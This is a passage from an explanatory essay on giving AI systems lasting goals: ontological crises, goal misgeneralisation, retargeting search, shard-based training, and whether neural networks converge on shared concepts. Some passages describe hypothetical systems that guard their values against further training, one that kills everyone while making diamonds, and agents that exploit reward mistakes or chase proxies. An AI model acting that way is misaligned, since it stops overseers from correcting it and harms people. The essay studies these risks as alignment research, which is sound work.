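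De Blanc first stated this problem formally in 2011 and called it an *ontological crisis*. He treated an ontology as a finite set of hidden states, which change with the agent's actions and produce its sensor readings. He wanted the translation from the old model to the new one to depend on how the states behave, not on their labels, and to match nearly identical models almost state for state. In his corridor example, translating an interior place into the new model and back returned the original place about 85 per cent of the time. Applied to diamond, a method like his would probably count carbon-14 as carbon if the sensors registered only chemistry, and might divide it between carbon and nitrogen if they also registered weight. De Blanc assumed that the sensors stay the same and left open what should happen when someone replaces them. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their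 own values.

An ontological crisis can happen without new discoveries in physics. Arbital notes that a realistic system would describe the world at several levels, in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Such a system could find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered anything new about matter, and a goal written in terms of the old representation would still lose its referent.

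### Having a concept and pursuing it

Even if a system has an accurate concept of diamond under the new physics, its goal may be tied to something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent trained to play a video game that rewarded it only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going to the end of the level had earned as much of it as collecting the coin.

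That example leaves open whether the agent had a clear concept of the coin at all. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined the internal activity of an agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, as it found its way around a grid. This activity encoded where the agent was and where its goal was, but goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task also biased its behaviour. A system can therefore represent its goal correctly and still be drawn to something else.

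Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, explains the gap between learning a concept and wanting what it refers to by describing a future brain-like system with two learning processes. One updates beliefs from observations, and the other updates desires from rewards. A person who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief, but their desires don't change. Similarly, the first process could improve the system's concept of diamond, but this would not make the system want diamonds.

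Two systems can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what a goal refers to. If both know everything about isotopes but only one counts carbon-14 as carbon, they will make identical predictions, so no experiment could show either of them that it was wrong. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) makes the general argument, using the example of a goal to cure cancer set in 1950. Biologists have since learned that cancer is hundreds of different diseases, and the original goal doesn't specify how to handle that. The essay concludes that only constraints on how to interpret goals can stay fixed as intelligence grows, not the goals themselves.

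This goes too far for diamond. The two systems disagree about isotopes but agree about practically every diamond that exists, and a goal with unclear boundary cases is still much more definite than no goal. The essay allows that a goal could keep its meaning if something other than prediction, such as a privileged ontology, fixed that meaning. Natural abstractions could provide a short list of things for a goal to refer to, but someone would still have to attach the goal to the right one.

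### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed attaching the goal to the concept by hand, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would look inside a trained system for its concept of the intended target and for the process that searches for plans. They would then rewire that process to look for plans that achieve the target. Nobody would have to teach the diamond goal through rewards, so the system would have no chance to learn "shiny objects" by mistake.

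The proposal assumes that the target is a natural abstraction, so that there is a concept to find. It also assumes that the system has a general search process that works for many goals. Wentworth thinks people have one. In the discussion under his post, he lists tasks that an acquaintance had taken on at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Evidently something in that person's mind can accept a new target and work out how to reach it.

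Wentworth listed several weaknesses himself. Researchers would probably have to compose a description of the target in the system's internal language, which is harder than picking out a ready-made concept. They would have to repeat the rewiring throughout training to keep a half-formed search from settling on a bad goal. He did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and even a good one might fail if the system handled an ontology shift badly.

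Several commenters doubted that advanced systems would have such a general search. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that speeds up its search with shortcuts that only help with winning. Making it aim to have as many pawns as possible instead would require replacing those shortcuts and recomputing its table of endgames. Wentworth had answered a similar objection by pointing out that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a useful guide to any destination. Both points seem right for diamond. A retargeted system could still use what it knew about mining and chemistry, but it might be poor at judging which research would lead to cheaper diamonds.

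The system may also not store its goal anywhere researchers could rewire it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a mouse can be directed towards cheese without representing the whole goal, because the environment supplies part of it. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that even if a system has a concept for what we care about, that concept may be too fuzzy to aim at.

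Researchers have redirected a few trained systems by editing their internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such edits to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The edits made the agent plan and follow a longer route than it needed, but did not change its goal.

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, came closer to changing the goal itself. They used π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. One simulated scene had two black bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction told the robot to put the bowl from the stove on a plate. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into simpler features. They then replaced the features of "stove" with those of "wooden cabinet"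 without changing the text of the instruction. With the best choice of features, the robot moved the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs, compared with none when they inserted random features.

The best choice of features varied from scene to scene, and in some scenes random features also redirected the robot fairly often. Perales Valdes and Garg had to select scenes in which the instruction mattered, because in one set of tasks the model succeeded 61 times out of 100 with no instruction. They also got similar results without the autoencoder. Adding a fixed vector, equal to twice the average difference in activity between the two words, redirected the robot in 8 to 10 runs out of 10.

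The results also count against a goal being stored in one place. In 39 of 40 trials, the robot still completed its original task at least 80 per cent of the time after a single feature was removed. The part of the model that reads the instruction has 18 layers, numbered from 0. Replacing the activity at the goal word redirected the robot up to layer 6 when the word gave an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when it identified the object. When Perales Valdes and Garg also replaced the activity for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, they could redirect the robot up to layer 13. So by the middle layers, information about the goal had spread well beyond the goal word.

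This is good evidence that editing a representation can change what a system pursues. However, the robot already knew how to do both tasks, and the researchers reapplied the edit every time the model chose its next movements. Preserving a goal through years of further learning is a much harder problem.

In 2023 Byrnes suggested a plan similar to Wentworth's, in which engineers find a concept such as "human flourishing", turn it into a very strong desire and then stop or restrict further changes to the system's desires. He later discussed what might keep such a goal in place. If desires keep changing to fit the rewards, the system will learn to exploit every mistake in the reward function, but if they stop changing while its concepts keep developing, it becomes vulnerable to ontological crises. A desire for diamond frozen before the system learned about nuclei would be no better than the utility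 function that counts type-6 objects.

Byrnes has no solution to this and has become more pessimistic about his plan. He does describe a middle course of pausing the changes only in certain situations. In his account, people learn compassion from being with others in person, but they don't unlearn it while thinking about strangers far away.

### A training story and its critics

Alex Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, argued that ordinary training might attach the goal without any rewiring. His imagined system first learns about the world from large and varied data, which gives it a concept of diamond if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs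 or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. "Diamond" is one of its few existing concepts that separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so training should strengthen decisions based on that concept. At this stage the system doesn't know that it is in training, so it can't fake the right behaviour.

Turner calls the result a diamond *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. Training then moves on to simulated chess games and increasingly difficult mazes, always with a diamond at the end. As the system's world model improves, it may develop stranger concepts that could have replaced "diamond". But the shard already leads to reward, so training keeps strengthening it and the concept it uses. Eventually the system understands its own training and takes steps to protect its values. The trainers never define "diamond", because the system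 aims for typical examples. In the story the system also kills everyone, which Turner permits because he is only testing whether it ends up making diamonds.

This account depends on accurate labels. If the trainers sometimes reward the system for approaching a convincing fake, then "whatever the trainers take for a diamond" fits the rewards better than "diamond" does. Turner expects a few labeling mistakes to weaken the shard only slightly. The right shard also has to form early and keep its influence as training continues. A commenter on his post suggested that this may work less well in very large networks, where each training step makes a smaller change and may strengthen every useful influence at once, including unwanted ones.

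Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the plan would fail in several ways. A robot that only learned to approach diamonds would never become intelligent, while tasks that required thought would also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Its diamond-related goals would include proxies, such as glittering things or being close to a diamond. Once it began to reflect on its conflicting goals, nobody could predict which would prevail. The outcome of reflection is also hard to predict in people. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but the unease may prevail after reflection. Soares also objected that the original challenge was to build a system that definitely optimises one simple thing, and that making some diamonds along the way would teach us little about how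 to direct a mind towards a chosen goal.

Turner answered that his mazes and chess games do require thought, and that it doesn't matter if the system has other goals. If the diamond shard is strong when the system resolves conflicts between its goals, it will weigh against any resolution that leads to fewer diamonds. He agreed that the shard might well fail to form properly, but regarded this as a research question rather than a fatal flaw. He had never claimed to be building a pure maximiser, which he considers an unnatural kind of mind.

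Turner's answer is convincing within its scope, but it assumes a system that already has a strong goal concerning real diamonds, and Soares doubted that training would produce such a goal. A system with a shard for being near diamonds would protect that goal just as firmly. Neither argument depends on doubting that the system would have the concept of diamond, so at least for diamond, they disagree about whether training would attach the goal to that concept.

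One of Turner's open questions concerns an unusual ontology shift, in which a system that believes it is a robot discovers that it runs on servers in many places. Its world model could describe diamonds as well as before, but "near me" would no longer have an obvious meaning.

### Whether a system would protect its goal

In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022), Thane Ruthenis argued that if people can give a system a suitable goal early enough, the system will preserve that goal through a "sharp left turn", a sudden, very large increase in its abilities after which many safety methods would stop working. He reasoned that a system that understands its training has a reason to prevent changes to what it wants. He also expected it to try to work out what its goal really meant in each new ontology. He drew a comparison with humans, who no longer aim to leave as many descendants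 as possible, which is what evolution selected for, but whose values, he thought, had lasted and are now something people work to protect.

If Ruthenis is right, researchers only need to align a system slightly more capable than they are, and can leave the later translations to it. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to specify a suitable goal, instil it or make sure it would translate well. He also warned that a system with roughly human flaws might misunderstand its own goal and make the mistake permanent.

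One objection is that the system might perfectly keep a goal that was never the one we meant. A weak robot would go to the end of Turner's maze whether its goal was "make diamonds exist" or "be near diamonds". Once the robot can do whatever it likes, the first goal leads it to build factories, while the second might lead it to lock itself in a vault with a single diamond. It would guard either goal equally well, and we could not have told from its earlier behaviour which one it had.

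Readers also questioned the comparison with human history. One pointed out that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment, and that we would be appalled by the result if they had been put in charge of the galaxy. We can say that human values survived only if we pick out the ones that did, such as love and laughter. Ruthenis later commented that he believed his claim somewhat less strongly. He had come to think that even two people alive today might arrive at different utility functions if each fully worked out what they valued. He still thought that Stone Age and modern people, given thousands of years to consider it, might choose the same utility function for an AI system meant to make all humans happy.

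By 2025 his strategy had changed. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis describes himself as deeply sceptical of any direct attempt to solve "the instability of value reflection", the tendency of values to shift when a mind examines them. He now hopes to build a powerful world model that people can read and that isn't part of an agent. The model would define any unfamiliar concepts in simple steps, starting from a language people already understand. People could then use its knowledge to work on alignment themselves. Such a model might contain an excellent concept of diamond without having any goal attached to that concept.

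## Dogs, trees and the convergence of neural networks

Diamond can be defined in terms of atoms, but nobody has written such a definition for dogs. People and neural networks both learn the category from examples. We have good reason to expect different learners to form it, because someone who has studied the anatomy of a few dogs can predict most of the anatomy of the next one. A learner without the category would have to start afresh with each animal. Researchers can test this on a large scale because the internet holds an enormous number of captioned photographs of ordinary things.

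### How to compare two networks

When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which is that layer's *representation* of the input. Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because the lists may differ in length, and the tenth number in one network doesn't correspond to the tenth in another. But they can compare which inputs are close in each network, meaning that their lists are similar.

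Suppose we run the same 1,024 pictures through two networks. For a photograph of a beagle, we write down the ten closest pictures according to each network. If three pictures appear on both lists, the overlap for the beagle is 0.3. *Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average of this figure over all the pictures:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of inputs, k is the number of neighbours on each list, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists for input i in networks A and B. The method also works when one network takes pictures and the other takes text, as long as every picture has a caption. We then check whether the captions closest to the beagle's caption belong to the pictures closest to the beagle's picture.

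*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Each network gives a table K of these similarities, which we centre to remove whatever all the inputs have in common. CKA is then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results, and the bottom scales the answer so that identical tables score 1. Nearest-neighbour overlap is a *local* measure because it depends only on the closest inputs, while CKA is a *global* measure that is influenced most by big differences, such as those between dogs and aeroplanes.

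Neither measure tests translation directly. One network might describe each dog by its size and coat length, while another uses the same two quantities but multiplies coat length by ten. Each description can be computed from the other, so translation is perfect. But in the second network, a dog's nearest neighbours are dogs with similar coats, almost regardless of size, so the overlap between the two networks' sets of neighbours may be low. A low score therefore doesn't show that one of the networks lacks a concept.

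### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and they hypothesize that networks trained on either will recover similar information about that world.

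"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training objective. It grouped the models by how many tasks they could handle in a standard benchmark, then measured the nearest-neighbour overlap within each group. The most capable models represented images in very similar ways, while the weak models' representations varied.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched better also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this showed strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment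 with major differences still to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for a network that has to do more tasks. For example, a network that only has to tell dogs from aeroplanes could use the colour of the background, but that wouldn't help it to identify breeds or find a dog's legs. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range of possible representations further.

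Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealised world. Their proof concerns *contrastive* learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, such a learner arrives at

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring close together. If dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8 plus the constant. Now suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for captions, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions end up with the same similarities.

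Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions improved the match. They also tested the idea on colours, arranging them once by how often they occur near each other in photographs and once using language models trained only on text. Both arrangements roughly reproduced how people perceive colours as similar or different.

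### How much agreement chance produces

An overlap of 0.16 is roughly 16 times what we would expect by chance. If network B's lists were random, each picture on network A's list would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on B's list, because B's list contains k of the n − 1 other pictures. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, so random lists would share about one neighbour for every ten pictures. This chance level doesn't depend on the size of the networks.

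This isn't true of CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that its chance level rises with the width of the networks, meaning the number of values in each representation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA after the pairs have been shuffled:

average CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

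D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two representations. With 1,024 inputs, two networks that each use 50 dimensions score about 0.05 by chance, while two that each use 500 score 0.49. Larger networks can therefore score as more similar without having learned more about the world.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers adds to the problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

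To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After each shuffle they reran the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer. The threshold τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

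They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They named this the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

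A goal about dogs could probably survive this correction, because it depends much more on which animals belong together than on exactly how different a beagle is from a poodle.

### Whether the calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration can itself make a trend disappear. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's best score is 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. After calibration, the small model scores 0.33 and the large one 0.27, reversing their order. This can happen because the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold, and they may not be the layers that produced the best score.

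They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the trend in CKA with model size, where 1 means the score always rises with size and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the original score. In Pythia, the original score grew faster and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. A corrected version of CKA whose chance level is always zero also kept its trend.

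This is a good reason not to treat the global trend as refuted, but it doesn't establish the trend. Shi and colleagues had only three model sizes for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant result. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the numbers. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues didn't limit extreme values for BLOOMZ, the CKA trend halfway through the networks went from 0.70 to −1.00. The trend in nearest-neighbour overlap, which both sides in the dispute accept, went from 0.84 to −0.92.

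### Broad categories and finer distinctions

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a beagle may include every other dog. Two networks could then agree simply because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, made the test harder by increasing the number of pictures to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to others taken from the same angle, while a language model might match the photograph's caption to captions about the same make of car.

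An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, which for 15 million pictures is less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues answer that this isn't enough for convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap held steady as the collection grew. If one picture in a hundred shows a dog, a list of that length is about long enough to hold all the dogs. So the networks seem to roughly share the category "dog", but they disagree about which ten photographs of dogs are most like a given one.

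The tendency of stronger language models to match the vision model better also depended on the level of detail. It disappeared with a million pictures and ten neighbours, but returned when the lists of neighbours included 1 per cent of the pictures. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer language models and found that the match with vision had levelled off on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

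Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Their measurements show that the fall also depends on which networks are compared. As they enlarged a collection from 256 pictures to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between pairs of vision models fell much less. It hardly fell at all between copies of one Pythia model trained from different random starting values, so networks with the same design and training data can make the same fine distinctions.

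Missing information in the captions doesn't fully explain the disagreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues gave language models computer-written descriptions of up to 500 words for each picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Longer descriptions improved the match with vision models, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then compared how the models ranked every pair of pictures by similarity. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Within a single category, the figure rose to 77 to 85 per cent, which doesn't quite fit their conclusion that the models share broad categories and differ over details.

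These findings are encouraging for AI goals that depend on the concept "dog", but less so for goals that depend on finer distinctions. A system instructed to keep dogs healthy must tell a sleeping dog from a sedated one, and two networks could agree perfectly on which animals are dogs but disagree on which dogs are sedated.

### What the shared structure consists of

The two measures that Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences with a global measure that ignores distances. It used each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This overlap also grew with capability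 after calibration, but the trend weakened when the networks also had to agree on the links' lengths. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, much more than on distances.

The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but it is unclear whether that match grows with model size.

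Shi and colleagues also offer a possible reason why networks agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. In a small mathematical model, they trained two learners with different contrastive objectives. Given enough data, the two ranked all the distances among eight test inputs identically in 94 of 96 trials. One learner's distances were in effect the other's with a curve applied, which stretched some more than others without changing their order. But this doesn't account for real vision and language models, where such a curve explained almost none of the difference between them beyond what a simple change of scale explained.

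In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that networks represent each thing as a sum of a few attributes, so that "dog" might combine "animal", "furry" and "pet". They propose that different networks share these attributes but give them different strengths. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Perales Valdes and Garg used to edit a robot's goal, and compared the features these extracted. The features often matched across vision and language models better than the original representations did. This is useful for stating a goal because a feature is closer to a single concept than a whole representation is.

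They also found that language models and other text models agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if it came from having too few examples. By that rule, a word that is a hundred times rarer has about ten times the disagreement. So the match should be good for "dog" and worse for a rare breed. It is particularly doubtful for the unfamiliar things a powerful optimiser might create, because nobody has any examples of them.

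### Untrained networks that agree

Usama and Chang (2026) found in *Convergence Without Understanding* that training made language models less similar, the opposite of what we would expect if learning about the world makes networks alike. They ran 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness through 14 language models. The average similarity between the trained models, measured by CKA, was 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained versions with random values.

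Width could have inflated these figures, because Usama and Chang used CKA without calibration. But the overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher for the untrained networks (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). Chance would give 5/799, or about 0.006. Untrained networks know nothing about the world, so their agreement must come from receiving the same text and processing it through similar designs. This counts against treating high similarity between two language models as evidence of a shared picture of reality. It has less force against comparisons of vision with language, where the networks don't receive the same input.

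The trained models were also more alike in their earlier layers than in their later ones. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, could predict better than chance whether the network would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models represented the questions in similar ways but arrived at answers differently.

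The models were also more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve a problem correctly. In other subjects, a high similarity score may reflect shared confusion more than shared knowledge.

### Moving a concept from one network to another

A direct way to test whether concepts translate between networks is to find a concept in one network, map it into another and see whether it still works. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction, a pattern of activity that gets stronger when, for example, the input contains a dog. They can also add such a pattern to a network's activity to change its behaviour, and the pattern is then called a *steering vector*.

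Older experiments used *model stitching*, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, then check whether the combination works. Huh and colleagues describe several successes. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched together a network trained on photographs of objects and one trained on photographs of places, and the result still performed well. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones. Merullo and colleagues (2022) found that a single linear map could connect a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to caption pictures and answer questions about them.

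Some recent experiments transfer concepts between models more directly. Usama and Chang cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) that used linear maps to transfer concepts between language models and influence behaviour. Koepke and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who mapped the representations of one image-and-text model onto those of another, independently trained model using little more than a rotation. But Koepke and colleagues caution that many such results come from restricted settings. For instance, one method that matches pictures to words without paired examples was tested on collections of only 100 categories.

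Usama and Chang measured how well one concept transfers between language models. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then used the probe on a different model to predict that model's success. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels and 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The concept therefore transferred, but the probe was only about three percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

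"A question I will answer correctly" is an unusually hard concept to transfer. It depends on the particular model's abilities, so it is one of the reflective concepts that Yudkowsky expects to match worst. "Dog" should transfer more easily. The models also made little use of the information about whether they would answer correctly. When Usama and Chang removed it from a model's activity, only 1.5 per cent of answers changed, or 5.5 per cent in a broader test.

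A transfer between two networks can work even when their representations get a poor similarity score. Shi and colleagues proved this for a simple linear network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. If two training runs reach the best solution on the same data, each run's representation is an invertible linear function of the other's, so anything one represents can be computed from the other. But the distances between inputs may differ a good deal between the two representations. In a related experiment where each run had its own data, none of 48 pairs of runs passed their test of similarity under CKA. Adding a standard penalty on large weights made the runs agree once they had enough data.

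A goal would need a map that works in a more capable successor and on cases quite unlike the familiar inputs researchers use to fit these maps.

### The world or the learners

Networks might converge on "dog" because the category exists in the world for any capable learner to find, or because the networks are similar to each other. Alfred Harwood, who devised the black-and-white camera example, favors the second explanation. He argues that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits on memory and computing power, and goals.

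To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines two agents that can turn the squares of a six-by-six grid black or white. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, he expects the first to form the concept "top half" and the second "middle square", and neither to form the other's. An agent with enough memory could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares and wouldn't need either concept. He suggests that once the hypothesis includes all the necessary similarities between systems, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

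One reader replied that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves, so both would learn all the concepts. Another argued that narrow agents use only some of the natural abstractions, while a generally capable agent needs nearly all of them. It could in principle do without them, but only with vastly more computing power or data, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level.

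Others pointed out that people can overcome limited senses. Some deafblind people have learned to understand speech by feeling a speaker's face and throat. Huh and colleagues mention similar evidence from children born blind who later gained sight. The children couldn't at first match the shapes they saw to those they had felt, but they quickly learned to.

An oak is more closely related to a rose than to a pine, so a biologist who sorts plants only by descent has no group that corresponds to "tree". Someone who wants shade or timber needs that category, so Harwood is right that purposes affect which concepts a learner uses. But the biologist can still identify trees by their height and woody trunks. Similarly, a system that doesn't use our concept could still be able to compute it, which is enough for translation.

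Harwood's argument is stronger against the experiments than against the hypothesis. The networks tested have broadly similar designs and learned largely from material people produced. People took the photographs, usually of things they found interesting, and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to make systems that resemble people, which could itself produce convergence. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. The colour experiment has the same weakness, because a language model without a camera can learn how colours relate only from writers who could see them.

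Researchers have also compared neural networks with brains, which are built very differently. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared brain scans with the activity of language models and related systems. Most trained a linear map to predict a person's brain activity from a model's response to the same story or picture. Several found that larger models predicted it better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and accounted for the number of dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues interpret the evidence as a whole as supporting convergence. However, the language models learned from text written by people with similar brains, so it is hard to tell how much of the convergence comes from human data.

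Better evidence comes from early vision. Animals and artificial networks both develop detectors for edges at particular angles, and animals do so without learning from the internet. But an edge is a much simpler concept than a dog, and no one has yet shown this kind of agreement for everyday categories in learners with no human data.

The reason a system shares our concept of a dog matters if the system keeps learning, though it may not matter when we first use the concept to state a goal. Further learning should preserve the concept if it comes from the structure of the world. But if the system got it from human photographs and captions, it could drift away from the concept when it later learns mainly from its own experience. Systems that surpass people are the most likely to learn that way.

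### Similar representations with different referents

Even if two networks arrange every input in the same way, they may not represent the same thing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", so we can't say, as we would like to, that it represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake. The light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause the state, so it isn't clear why it should represent the dog and not one of those.

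Measures of similarity can't settle whether two networks have the same concept, because they compare only how the networks arrange inputs. Suppose one network's concept is "dog" and another's is "looks like a dog in a photograph". On a test containing only ordinary photographs, the two could have an overlap of 1. But a system trying to maximize the number of dogs would breed dogs if it used the first concept, and might print pictures of dogs if it used the second.

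Many philosophers answer Fodor by looking at what a state is for. On an influential account associated with Ruth Millikan, a state represents dogs if it evolved to help the animal respond to dogs. This account has difficulty with systems that have no evolutionary history. Donald Davidson illustrated the problem with a man created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The man is an exact copy of a living person, but none of his brain states evolved to do anything. Nicholas Shea replies that such a creature's states could come to represent things as it learned from its successes and failures. The same could be true of an AI system's states.

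Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a representation and what that representation contributes to success at a task. Perales Valdes and Garg took a step in that direction when they replaced "stove" with "wooden cabinet" and the robot went to fetch a different bowl. But if use helps determine what a concept refers to, the referent isn't fully settled before the system has a goal. A network that only sorts photographs has never had to treat a dog differently from a picture of one, so whether its concept comes to mean the animal may depend on which it later learns to pursue.

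## Chess and image recognition beyond human skill

People can give an AI system a lasting goal only if the concepts in that goal survive when the system becomes more capable than humans. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described a conjecture by Olah, who studies what neural networks learn internally, but cautioned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah conjectured that the simplest models are easy to understand, and that larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions. With more capacity, the concepts would become clearer again. Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but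 would become quite alien.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) argues that whether an AI system's concepts will differ from ours depends on the kind of concept. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs, further progress may hardly change its concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to recognise them than by the features people use. A highly capable system is much more likely to replace the concepts of physics, as people have done since ancient Greece. It would probably also invent specialised concepts for particular activities, as people did for chess.

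AI systems have passed human level at both chess and image recognition, and researchers have been able to look inside them.

### Human concepts in a self-taught player

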